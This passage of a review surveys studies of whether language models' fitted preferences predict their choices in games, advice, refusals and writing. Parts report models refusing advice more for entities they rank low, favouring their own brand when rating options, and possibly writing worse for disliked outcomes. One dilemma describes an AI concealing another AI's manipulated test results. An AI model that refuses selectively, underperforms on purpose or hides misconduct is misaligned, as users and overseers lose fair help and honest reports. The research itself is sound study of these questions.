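In the control condition, the questions and the games gave very different results for every weight except inequality, which was about zero in both. In the questions, all three models put about equal weight on their own and the recipient's payoff, and a large weight on the environment. In every game, the fitted altruism was close to zero. The environmental weight was also much lower than in the questions, and it was near zero for all three models in the resource game and for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game.

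Different preferences can still lead to the same choices, so Abels and colleagues also used the fit from the questions to predict what the models would do in the final round of each game. No rounds follow it, so poor planning cannot explain a wrong prediction. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more than the fit predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of the money and left their partners with little. Environmental outcomes were often worse than predicted, but this varied between models and games.

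Noise could explain some of this gap. The predictions used the precision and lapse rate estimated from the questions, and random errors pull a selfish player's predicted payoff down towards the middle of the range. But noise is unlikely to be the main cause, because the separate fits also give different estimates of altruism, about one-half for the questions and near zero for the games.

The drop in the environmental weight is harder to interpret. The questions offered a donation or a retired permit, while the games offered points on an experimental scale, and a model could reasonably weight these differently. The drop in altruism is better evidence of a change in behaviour, since both settings involve tokens for another player. However, the recipient in the questions is passive, whereas the partner in the games has its own tokens and makes its own choices.

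The models may also have recognised the questions as tests of generosity, or they may simplify decisions with several competing outcomes by concentrating on their own payoff. Abels and colleagues suggest varying the number of outcomes separately from the way the prompt presents them, which would help distinguish these explanations.

### How well the fits recovered the instructed priorities

When the models had a persona, the fitted weights broadly followed the instructions in both settings. The correlation between target and fitted weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the resource game and 0.83 in the questions. These correlations depend heavily on the extreme targets, which the fits recovered better than the intermediate ones.

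| Instructed value | Average fitted value in the games | Average fitted value in the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism 0 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| Altruism 1 | 0.929 | 0.958 |
| Inequality weight −1 | −0.988 | −0.967 |
| Inequality weight −0.5 | −0.270 | −0.338 |
| Money weight 1/3 | 0.471 | 0.293 |
| Money weight 1/2 | 0.484 | 0.346 |
| Money weight 1 | 0.984 | 0.626 |

The games barely distinguished a money weight of one-third from one of one-half. A fitted weight of 0.4 or 0.6 may also follow the persona's instruction as faithfully as the target of 0.5, because the persona tells the model to care strongly about both its own payoff and the environment but does not specify how many tokens an environmental point is worth.

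The persona that cares only about the environment is not ambiguous in this way, because its environmental weight should be 1 in every game. The last column of this table converts the average fitted weights into a price, assuming all the remaining weight is on money.

| Game | Fitted environmental weight | Tokens the model would give up for one environmental point |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 0.879 | 7.3 |
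| Collective risk | 0.985 | 66 |
| Common-pool resource | 0.423 | 0.7 |

A perfectly obedient model would give up any number of tokens for one environmental point. Weights fitted in the public goods or collective-risk game predict that the models would give up two tokens for one point, but the weight fitted in the resource game predicts that they would not. The weight fitted to the questions was 0.945, so an evaluator who had used only the questions would not have expected the low weight in the resource game.

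The resource game may explain part of the difference. Its stock cannot grow beyond a fixed capacity, so when the stock is full and regenerating quickly, a model can harvest some of it without making the environment worse. Once the stock has collapsed, no choice can restore it. Choices in these situations reveal little about concern for the environment. Abels and colleagues do not determine whether the low weight comes from the game, the formula or a real change in what the models prioritise.

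### What the error parameters add

To test whether the fitted preferences and errors were both useful, Abels and colleagues predicted choices in scenarios left out of the fit. They compared the full fit with four simpler alternatives.

| Preferences | Errors | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| As instructed | None | The full fit generally predicted better on every measure |
| As instructed | Fitted precision only | The full fit predicted significantly better in every game |
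| As instructed | All five fitted | The full fit predicted significantly better in every game |
| Fitted | None | The full fit predicted better on most measures |

In the third comparison, both sides have the same error parameters, so the advantage must come from letting the preferences differ from the instructions. The models therefore departed from their personas in ways regular enough to predict. The advantage was smaller than in the first comparison, which suggests that errors account for part of the gap between the models and a perfectly obedient agent.

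The last comparison is less informative about the errors. Without any error parameters, the fit treats the model as almost perfectly consistent, so a few surprising choices can distort the fitted preferences. This shows that a fit needs some allowance for error, but not that it needs five parameters. No one has yet compared the full fit with one that includes only preferences and precision, which is essentially the softmax model that Yamin and colleagues used for diagnosis. Until someone does, an evaluator can't tell whether modelling planning, repetition and lapses is worth the extra complexity.

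### Predicting one game from another

For the transfer test, Abels and colleagues froze all the parameters fitted in one game, including those for errors, and recalculated the value of each choice under another game's rules. They compared the resulting predictions with those of an agent that almost always makes the best choice for the instructed goals. The transferred fit used neither the persona's wording nor any choices from the new game.

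| Measure | Transferred fit compared with the instructed agent | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Better in most transfers, including all those to the collective-risk game | Slightly worse for Qwen in transfers to the resource game, and for Muse from the resource game to the public goods game |
| Log-likelihood | Better in every transfer | None |
| Score that gives credit for near misses | Better in every transfer | None |
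| Calibration | Better in most transfers | From the resource game to the public goods game |
| Match to overall payoffs and environmental outcomes | Mixed, but better in all transfers from the collective-risk game | Worse for all three models from the resource game to the public goods game |

The log-likelihood result is much less impressive than it looks, because the instructed agent is almost deterministic, with a precision parameter of 10,000 in the held-out comparisons. If such an agent is selfish and the model contributes one token at a cost of 0.4, the log-likelihood of that choice is about −400. Guessing at random among the 11 numbers would score −2.4. One unexpected token therefore lowers the instructed agent's log-likelihood as much as about 170 random guesses would, so almost any prediction that allows for mistakes would beat it.

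Accuracy is a fairer measure here, but the gains in accuracy could come from either the transferred preferences or the transferred errors. An evaluator could separate the two by giving the instructed agent the errors fitted in the first game. If the transferred fit still predicted better, the preferences would have provided useful information beyond the instructions.

Some separate evidence suggests that the preferences did carry over. Across the personas, the weights fitted in one game correlated with those fitted in another about as strongly as the instructed targets did, and sometimes more strongly. For inequality, the weights from different games generally matched each other more closely than they matched the targets, so the models seem to have misread or modified some instructions in the same way across games. Weights from the questions were less predictive, particularly for money and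 the environment. The pattern was less consistent for Muse than for the other two models.

#### Why the first game matters

For all three models and on every measure, the collective-risk game predicted the other two games better than they predicted each other. Abels and colleagues suggest that this is because it resembles both. Contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and players can prevent a collective loss by staying on the right side of a threshold, as in the resource game.

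The range of incentives may also have helped. In some of the collective-risk scenarios, a selfish player gains by covering the shortfall, but in others only a player who cares about the partner or the environment would do so. A model that contributes in both kinds is easy to distinguish from one that contributes only in the first. In the resource game, selfishness and concern for the environment often both favour restraint. If this explanation is right, evaluators should fit preferences in the task where different preferences lead to the most varied choices, even if another task looks more like the one they want to predict.

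#### The limits of the transfer result

The transfer scores average over the 23 personas with targets, and the persona was in the prompt for both games. They therefore show that a model interprets the same instruction similarly under different rules. They do not show how well an evaluator could predict a model without a persona, which is closer to the diagnostic case. The control condition gives only indirect evidence on this. Without a persona, altruism stayed near zero in all three games, but the environmental weight varied.

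Abels and colleagues also used only one description of each game and one wording of each persona. Other wordings might have changed the weights, as rewording changed some models' risk attitudes in Buchanan and Foster's experiment. The prompt disclosed the rules the partners followed, and no game lasted more than five rounds. If the prompt didn't disclose a partner's rules, a model might contribute less because it expected to be exploited, and the fitted weights could then make it look more selfish than it is.

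### The same economic problem in a different setting

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) varied the story around a decision, whereas Abels and colleagues kept it fixed. They studied mostly small open-weight models in two tasks and estimated a different preference in each. They described each task in several ways while keeping its mathematical structure the same, but they did not use the estimate from either task to predict behaviour in the other.

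The first task was a dictator game, in which the model offers another player a share of a sum of money and keeps the rest. If the other player refuses, the model keeps everything, so a selfish model should offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, whatever the size of the sum, but Gemma 3 always offered zero when it had no persona.

Some models made very different choices when their role changed. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended an offer of about 1% when it was advising the player, but offered about 44% when asked to take the player's place. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 1% and 45%. An evaluator who fitted preferences to the advice would have badly mispredicted these models' own offers.

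Cook and colleagues then rewrote the game as a currency trade, in which a trader decides what discount to offer a buyer. The trader again does best by offering nothing. The models' answers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. The models' written reasoning suggests that their answers changed partly because the new story steered them away from what they had learned about the dictator game in training. This supports, but doesn't prove, the idea that the models in the study by Abels and colleagues recognised the standard questions.

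The change may be rational, since people could think it fair to share a windfall with a stranger but see no reason to give a bank a discount. A preference that depends on who receives the money could explain both answers, but the usual formula for inequality aversion includes only the size of each payoff, so it predicts the same offer in both stories.

#### Patience in a job search

The second task was a job search. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a wage offer and either accepts the job permanently or collects unemployment benefit and waits for another offer. A patient worker holds out for a higher wage. Cook and colleagues found the wage at which each model switched from rejecting to accepting, and worked out the discount factor that would make that threshold optimal. A discount factor of 0.6 means that income tomorrow is worth 60% as much as the same income today.

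The average discount factors mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Even for one model and one version of the story, the discount factor typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 across different wages, benefits and other conditions. Some choices had no sensible discount factor because the model accepted a wage below the benefit it was already receiving.

Cook and colleagues also described the problem as the sale of a financial asset that pays a regular dividend. Their regressions imply these discount factors under otherwise average conditions:

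| Model | Selling an asset | Searching for a job |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Phi 4 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

The job story made the first two models more patient and Phi 4 less patient, so an evaluator could not have corrected for the change of story by applying the same adjustment to every model.

The effects of personas also transferred poorly. In the dictator game, a regression on the persona and its place in the prompt explained 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but in the job search, personas explained only about 1% of the variation in its behaviour. These personas gave demographic details, such as age and occupation, and did not specify how patient the model should be. That may be why they had less influence than the personas used by Abels and colleagues, which described the relevant priorities directly.

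One intervention did carry over between stories. Cook and colleagues used the currency version of the game to find the difference in a model's internal activity between being told to be rational and being told to be fair. They then added this difference to the model's activity in the original dictator game, which moved its offers towards zero or towards half, depending on the direction. The models therefore seem to use some of the same internal features in both versions, even though they answer them differently. Similar interventions for patience and risk tolerance in the job search worked for some models but not others.

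### From general principles to particular cases

A model's stated principles might also help predict its new decisions. *Alignment Revisited* tested this with 23 general questions, such as whether employees' pay should be proportional to their contribution. It used the original wording and ten paraphrases of each question to measure how often a model chose each principle. It then compared these rates with the model's choices in 124 specific scenarios on the same themes.

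For example, if a model supports a principle in 9 of 11 versions of the question (82%) but follows it in only 5 of 10 scenarios (50%), the deviation is 0.32. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it varied by topic. GPT-4.1's averages ranged from 0.203 for fairness to 0.617 for reciprocity. The study had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average, although it did choose in specific scenarios.

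These deviations show that the models' general answers predicted their choices in the scenarios poorly, but not that the models lacked stable preferences. GPT-4.1 agreed that it could be acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to save five, but not into two people to save five. Both choices are consistent with requiring at least three lives saved for each one sacrificed. A fitted loss function can represent such a threshold, but a principle that is simply for or against sacrifice cannot.

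Other cases are harder to explain as a trade-off. When a colleague who had contributed 5% less than others demanded an equal bonus, GPT-4.1 attributed the demand to self-interest. When the scenario made GPT-4.1 the employee who had contributed less, it attributed the same demand to the difficulty of measuring performance. The stakes were identical, so a preference that doesn't depend on whose bonus is in question could not predict both answers. But the study has only about five scenarios for each general question, too few to estimate how much each such detail matters.

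### What the transferable tasks have in common

The successful transfers between games had several features that the other comparisons lacked.

| Change of task | What stayed the same | What changed | Did the preferences carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One game to another | Outcomes, number scale, persona and much of the wording | Rules linking choices to outcomes | Usually, with uneven weights |
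| Questions to games, without a persona | Money for oneself and another player | Format, environmental benefit and the other player's role | Poorly |
| Dictator game to currency trade | The chooser's possible payoffs | Story and social relationship | Poorly |
| Job search to asset sale | Mathematical structure | Story | Poorly for several models |
| General principle to scenario | Broad theme | Stakes, roles and level of detail | Often poorly |

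Cook and colleagues kept the mathematical structure and changed only the story, but the shared structure was not enough for preferences to carry over. Results from the games suggest that preferences can carry over between tasks with different rules when the outcomes are described in the same terms and the model is asked for the same kind of answer. A model's preferences may therefore depend more on how a prompt presents the outcomes than on the calculation that connects them to its choices. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies used different models and no single experiment varied these features one at a time.

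A one-round public goods game with a fixed partner is equivalent to a question about dividing money, because each possible contribution leads to a known payoff for both players. An evaluator could therefore use Abels and colleagues' materials to test directly whether presentation changes a model's choices, by showing it the same 11 pairs of payoffs as a game and as a list of options, with and without a persona. If the model shared the money in the list but kept it in the game, the presentation would explain the difference, since the payoffs would be identical. If it made the same choices in both, the failure to transfer would more likely come from the different payoffs, the extra outcomes or the partner's role.

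The evaluator could use the same method to prepare a transfer from diagnosis to triage. They would first describe the triage decision in the language of the diagnostic prompts and test the frozen costs on that version, then switch to the wording of the hospital's triage system.

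## Testing whether preferences carry over to advice, refusals and written work

People often ask language models for advice or writing, not just a choice from a list. Researchers have tested whether a model's ranking of outcomes predicts how it handles these requests. The rankings predicted advice about the ranked items very well, and refusals to give that advice fairly well. They barely predicted the quality of a model's work when a preferred outcome depended on that work.

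### Advice about items the model has already ranked

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five frontier models at the UK AI Security Institute. They don't name the models or the 72 possible donation recipients they asked about. To measure preferences, they showed each model all 2,556 pairs of recipients, asked which had the more positive impact on the world, and ranked the recipients by how often the model chose them.

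In separate conversations, the researchers posed as a lottery winner who wanted to give the prize away. One prompt asked which of two entities should get $1,000, and another asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities. The table compares the answers with the original ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What the model did | Format | Rank correlation with the original ranking |
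|---|---|---|
| Ranked the entities by how much good they do | List of 36 | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Advised which of two entities to support | Pairs | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advised how to divide $100,000 | List of 36 | 0.80 to 0.91 |

The models' advice on pairs of entities matched the original ranking more closely than their direct rankings of lists did. Switching from pairs to a list seems to have changed the order more than switching from a preference question to a request for advice did. The comparison is rough because the lists covered only half of the entities.

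The high correlations are less impressive because the two questions were nearly the same. A model can answer both by judging which entity does more good, and the $100,000 prompt included an instruction to give more to the more useful entities. An evaluator could still use the ranking to predict which causes a model will recommend.

Using separate conversations was still a sensible precaution. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) studied when models' self-descriptions predict their behaviour, and concluded that some of the agreement between the two within a session comes from the shared context and not from a lasting disposition. Giving a model a persona made its self-descriptions more stable across sessions but did not restore their link with its behaviour.

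### Changing a preference to see whether ratings follow

A correlation cannot show that a preference causes the advice, since both might reflect the same facts about the entities. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested causation more directly by changing the preference in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave models a list of positive and negative words and asked them to write the name of one of two AI systems next to each. When they told GPT-4o in the system prompt that it was ChatGPT, 94% of its answers favoured GPT over Gemini. When they told it that it was Gemini, 0.2% did.

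GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated job candidates who had praised a particular AI system, as well as security software and medical chatbots that ran on one. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched the identity in the prompt. But the differences were small. When the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave the candidate who had praised GPT an average of 5.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.98 for the one who had praised Gemini. The bias was usually in the direction that the word associations predicted, but much smaller than predicted.

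The study also found that at least 90% of GPT-4o's answers in ChatGPT's web interface favoured GPT-4o over its competitors. Through the API, the interface that other programs use, the share fell to between 51% and 53% without a line identifying the model. An evaluator who used only the API would have missed a preference that the public encountered.

A model's associations do not always affect its decisions. Lehr and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs but did not systematically favour men when choosing candidates for those jobs. Developers may have trained it to avoid sex discrimination in hiring but not favouritism towards AI systems, although neither study tested this.

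### Refusals and accuracy

Slama and colleagues also tested whether models were less willing to help with entities they ranked lower. They removed the prompts that had pushed models to answer in the donation tests above, then repeated each question about two entities until the model gave a usable answer, up to a limit of 100 attempts. They used the number of attempts to measure how often the model refused.

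In another test, the user asked for help with a yes-or-no question from BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, and promised to donate the prize for a correct answer to one of the entities. A positive correlation in this table means that the model favoured entities it had ranked higher, by recommending them more, refusing less or answering more accurately.

| Model | Donation advice on pairs | Refusals of donation advice | Accuracy on reading questions | Refusals of reading questions |
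|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 | Did not refuse |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 | Did not refuse |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

All five models refused more often to give donation advice about entities they ranked lower. The correlations between rank and refusal combine all the questions about each entity, which averages out much of the noise. For individual questions, a regression on the two entities' ratings explained only 5% to 31% of the variation in the number of attempts. An evaluator could therefore use the ranking to predict which entities the model refuses to advise on most often, but not to predict reliably whether it will refuse a particular question.

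Some of these refusals may be reasonable advice. A model that rates neither entity as deserving the money has a good reason not to choose, and refusals rose most steeply when both entities had low ratings. This doesn't explain refusals on the reading questions, where the user had already decided where the money would go. On those questions, Model D refused more often for entities it ranked higher, the reverse of its behaviour in the donation task, so a prediction based on the donation results would have got the direction wrong.

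The accuracy results were also inconsistent, and the effects were tiny even where the correlations were high. Model C had a correlation of 0.64, but its accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

Slama and colleagues found no significant effect on two sets of harder tasks, GAIA (general assistance) and Cybench (hacking), in which the models could use software tools and search the web. But for each model they compared only 400 Cybench runs for preferred entities with 400 for the others. If a model solved about half the tasks, chance alone could produce a difference of seven percentage points, so the test could not have detected an effect as small as the one on the reading questions. They also report no positive control for these tasks, such as a prompt asking the model to try harder, so we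 do not know whether any appeal would have improved performance.

### Better writing for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether preferred outcomes improve a model's writing, with controls of this kind. They studied seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. For each model, they fitted the Thurstonian utilities that Mazeika and colleagues used to four kinds of outcome: saving people of a given religion, saving people of a given nationality, saving animals of a given species, and enacting a policy. The fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

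They then asked each model to enter a competition by writing an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund a stated outcome. Each comparison used two prompts for the same task, one with an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the texts in both orders without seeing the outcomes.

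The judges compared 8,400 pairs of texts and reached a tie on 4,535. In the remaining pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time. The table compares this rate with the controls, also leaving out ties.

| Text expected to differ | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Direct appeal to make an effort | Same prompt without the appeal | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
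| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | Competition with no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The appeal to effort shows that the models could write better than they did by default, and that the judges could detect the improvement. The harmful outcomes made the writing worse, so the sponsor's offer did affect what the models wrote.

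The result does not rule out a small effect. A true win rate of 53.6% would still fit the data, and that effect would be about 13% as large as the effect of the appeal to effort. Zhou and Ackerman also report no reliable improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but this is weaker evidence because each combination had only about 138 untied pairs on average. After the correction for multiple tests, the preferred side would have had to win well over 60% of those pairs for an improvement to count as reliable.

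Word counts show a similar pattern, so the judges' taste is not the main reason for the null result. The appeal to effort lengthened essays by 17 words and failure reports by 66, while a preferred outcome changed each by less than two words. Letting the models reason before writing their essays did not change the result.

#### What the rankings mostly measured

The high accuracy on held-out choices comes partly from questions that involve comparing numbers of lives. In the religion questions, a model might choose between saving 1,000 Buddhists and saving one atheist. The fits were most accurate for religion, at 98.6%. They were least accurate, at 92.1%, for policies, which had no numbers of lives to compare.

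The preferred and less preferred outcomes in the writing test could also differ in both the number of lives at stake and the nationality of the people. The test is therefore better evidence on whether models write better when more lives are at stake than on whether nationality affects how well they write. A test of nationality's effect would keep the number of lives fixed and change only the nationality.

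#### Whether the models believed the offer

One objection is that the models may have realised there was no sponsor, and so had no reason to work harder for a bigger prize. Ackerman replies that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the models' writing. He adds that when the models reasoned in writing, they rarely expressed suspicion and much more often took the offer at face value.

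The results for harmful outcomes show that the models responded to the text of the offer, but not that they believed it. Developers train models to avoid helping with harmful requests, and a mention of biological weapons might trigger some of that avoidance even in a story that the model recognises as fictional. An experimenter could test this by keeping the harmful sentence and adding that the sponsor has already withdrawn. If the writing were still worse, the effect would not depend on belief in the offer. The models' written reasoning is better evidence of belief, although a model might not write down every doubt.

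#### Why a preference might not change effort

Even a model that believes the offer and maximises expected utility might write equally well for both outcomes. Suppose that, compared with no outcome, saving 1,000 people is worth 10 units to the model and saving one person is worth 2. If extra care raises its chance of winning by five percentage points, that care is worth 0.5 units for the larger prize and 0.1 for the smaller. Whatever keeps the model from writing its best text by default counts as the disutility of extra care. The model should write more carefully for the larger prize than for the smaller one only if this disutility is between 0.1 and 0.5 units.

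If the model's penalty for effort were below 0.1, it would take extra care in both cases. The success of direct appeals to effort is evidence against this, because it shows that the models had room to improve. Otherwise, either the penalty is above 0.5 or the models do not weigh effort against outcomes at all. If a high penalty were the obstacle, the preferred side should start to win more often once the difference in utility is large enough. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable trend of this kind, which is slight evidence that the models do not weigh effort against outcomes.

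The fitted utilities also rank outcomes only relative to each other, so they do not show whether the model would prefer a low-ranked outcome to nothing happening. Saving one person ranks low but still gives a model a reason to win, while a policy it strongly dislikes, such as a national ban on abortion, might give it a reason to lose.

The data show a hint of such an effect. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman says the excess at the largest gaps came entirely from the policies and seems to reflect worse writing for disliked policies, not better writing for liked ones. This could be chance, since the trend was not significant in any of the four kinds of outcome. The evaluator could test for the effect by adding "nothing happens" to the list of outcomes, refitting the utilities, and comparing outcomes the model ranks above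 "nothing happens" with those it ranks below.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that apparently misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern". This is fair if the worry is that a model will secretly work less hard for outcomes it dislikes. But a model that advises a government on where to send medical aid can favour one country over another without any extra effort, and the donation results suggest that its advice could closely follow its ranking of countries.

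### From ranked values to open-ended conduct

Other studies rank broad values, such as honesty or privacy, instead of specific outcomes. Such a ranking could apply to many more situations, but the evaluator has to decide which values each situation involves.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, ranked 16 values in over 20 models. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two-action dilemmas and label the values behind each action, then tested the models on 3,000 of these dilemmas. In one, an AI system can report that another AI has manipulated its test results, or hide this to protect promising medical trials. Reporting the manipulation counts as a win for truthfulness over the values that support hiding it.

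When GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were asked directly which of two values was more important, the resulting rankings had correlations of −0.12 and −0.32 with the rankings from the dilemmas. With only 16 values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so the stated rankings were poor predictors but not necessarily reversed. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas.

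Chiu and colleagues report that rankings based on the dilemmas can predict risky behaviour, but some of their evidence comes from the same choices used to produce the rankings. For each value, they compare how often the model's action is risky when it involves that value and when it does not. If 30% of the actions that support care were deceptive, compared with 15% of the others, the relative risk would be 2. Since the value and the deception are both labels on the same action, the relative risk mainly describes the dilemmas.

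They also report that values predict behaviour in HarmBench, a separate test that uses harmful requests. This is closer to out-of-distribution prediction. However, as Slama and colleagues point out, the correlation is across models. It might help an evaluator choose the safer of two models, but not predict which harmful requests either one will answer.

Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, used open-ended answers to 43,960 questions from an earlier study, in which an automatic grader had scored how strongly each answer expressed two competing values. They fitted a strength to each value, so that the difference between two strengths determines the odds that one value wins. These strengths correctly predicted from 62.4% of held-out comparisons for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4, where guessing would score 50%.

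The researchers also tested the rankings in a new kind of conversation, in which another AI system talked to four of the models over several turns and a grader scored the values they expressed. The results mostly agreed with the original rankings, but less so for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because its preferences were weaker. For example, the fitted strengths gave "dramatic craft" a 99.9% chance of beating "narrative restraint" in Grok-4, but only an 85% chance in GPT-4.1-mini. This was a favourable test, because it used only 20 pairs of values and the researchers looked for pairs on which they expected strong preferences.

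The same rankings generally failed to predict refusals. Hua and colleagues reworded requests that a model might refuse to include values it ranked highly. For example, Grok-4 ranked "academic excellence" highly, so a request for reasons why women are terrible drivers also mentioned that the user had just sat a calculus exam. The changes did not reduce refusals overall. But a model could value academic excellence highly and still have no reason to answer, because insulting women does not promote academic excellence, even when the user has just sat an exam.

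A model's priorities can also change when it answers in free text instead of choosing from fixed options. Slama and colleagues report that "Generative value conflicts reveal LLM priorities" (Liu et al., 2025) found that models shift from protective values towards personal ones in open-ended evaluation. An evaluator who relied on multiple-choice questions might therefore expect a model to be more protective in conversation than it is.

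### Whether similarity to the original choice explains the results

A simple explanation is that preferences carry over when the new behaviour requires the model to compare the same things again.

| New behaviour | Does it require the original comparison? | How well the preferences predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Donation advice | Yes | Very well |
| Refusing to give donation advice | Partly | Fairly well across entities, poorly for single questions |
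| Expressing values over a longer conversation | Yes, in a new setting | Mostly well when the preference was strong |
| Rating candidates and software linked to an AI system | Indirectly | Usually the right direction, but a small effect |
| Choosing actions in dilemmas, predicted from stated values | Yes, but in specific cases | Poorly |
| Answering reading questions to benefit an entity | No | Inconsistently, with tiny effects |
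| Writing to win a preferred outcome | No | No detectable effect |

Slama and colleagues provide the best evidence for this explanation because they used the same models and entities throughout. The correlations were highest for advice, lower for refusals to give that advice, and lowest for accuracy on an unrelated task.

But the tasks also differed in other ways. Developers train models strongly to be helpful, which could suppress the effect of preferences on accuracy while still letting them affect matters of opinion. Slama and colleagues suggest this explanation and propose testing models with different amounts of helpfulness training. Accuracy may also be harder to change than advice, whatever the model prefers.

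The dilemma results are harder to explain. Chiu and colleagues asked models to choose between values both directly and in dilemmas, but the direct answers did not predict the choices in the dilemmas. Abels and colleagues similarly found that answers to questions about dividing tokens were poor predictors of how models without a persona divided them in games. Differences in detail between the tasks could explain these failures, but that explanation can never be proved wrong if we call a task dissimilar only after the prediction fails. People who do not know the results should therefore rate how similar each task is to the original question, and the evaluator should then check whether the ratings predict how well preferences carry over.

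An evaluator could also use a single piece of writing to test separately whether a model's preferences affect how it compares entities and how much effort it makes. For example, the model could write a profile of each entity for a possible donor, and blind judges could score how favourable and how well written each profile is. If only the favourability scores followed the model's ranking of the entities, the format could not explain the difference, because both scores would be for the same text.

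The same design would work for the diagnostic costs. The model would write a letter to each patient, and the judges would record how urgently the letter recommended treatment and how clearly it explained the condition. With the invented costs used earlier, and no option to defer, the letters should start recommending treatment when the risk reaches about 20%. The costs give no basis for predicting how clear the letters will be.
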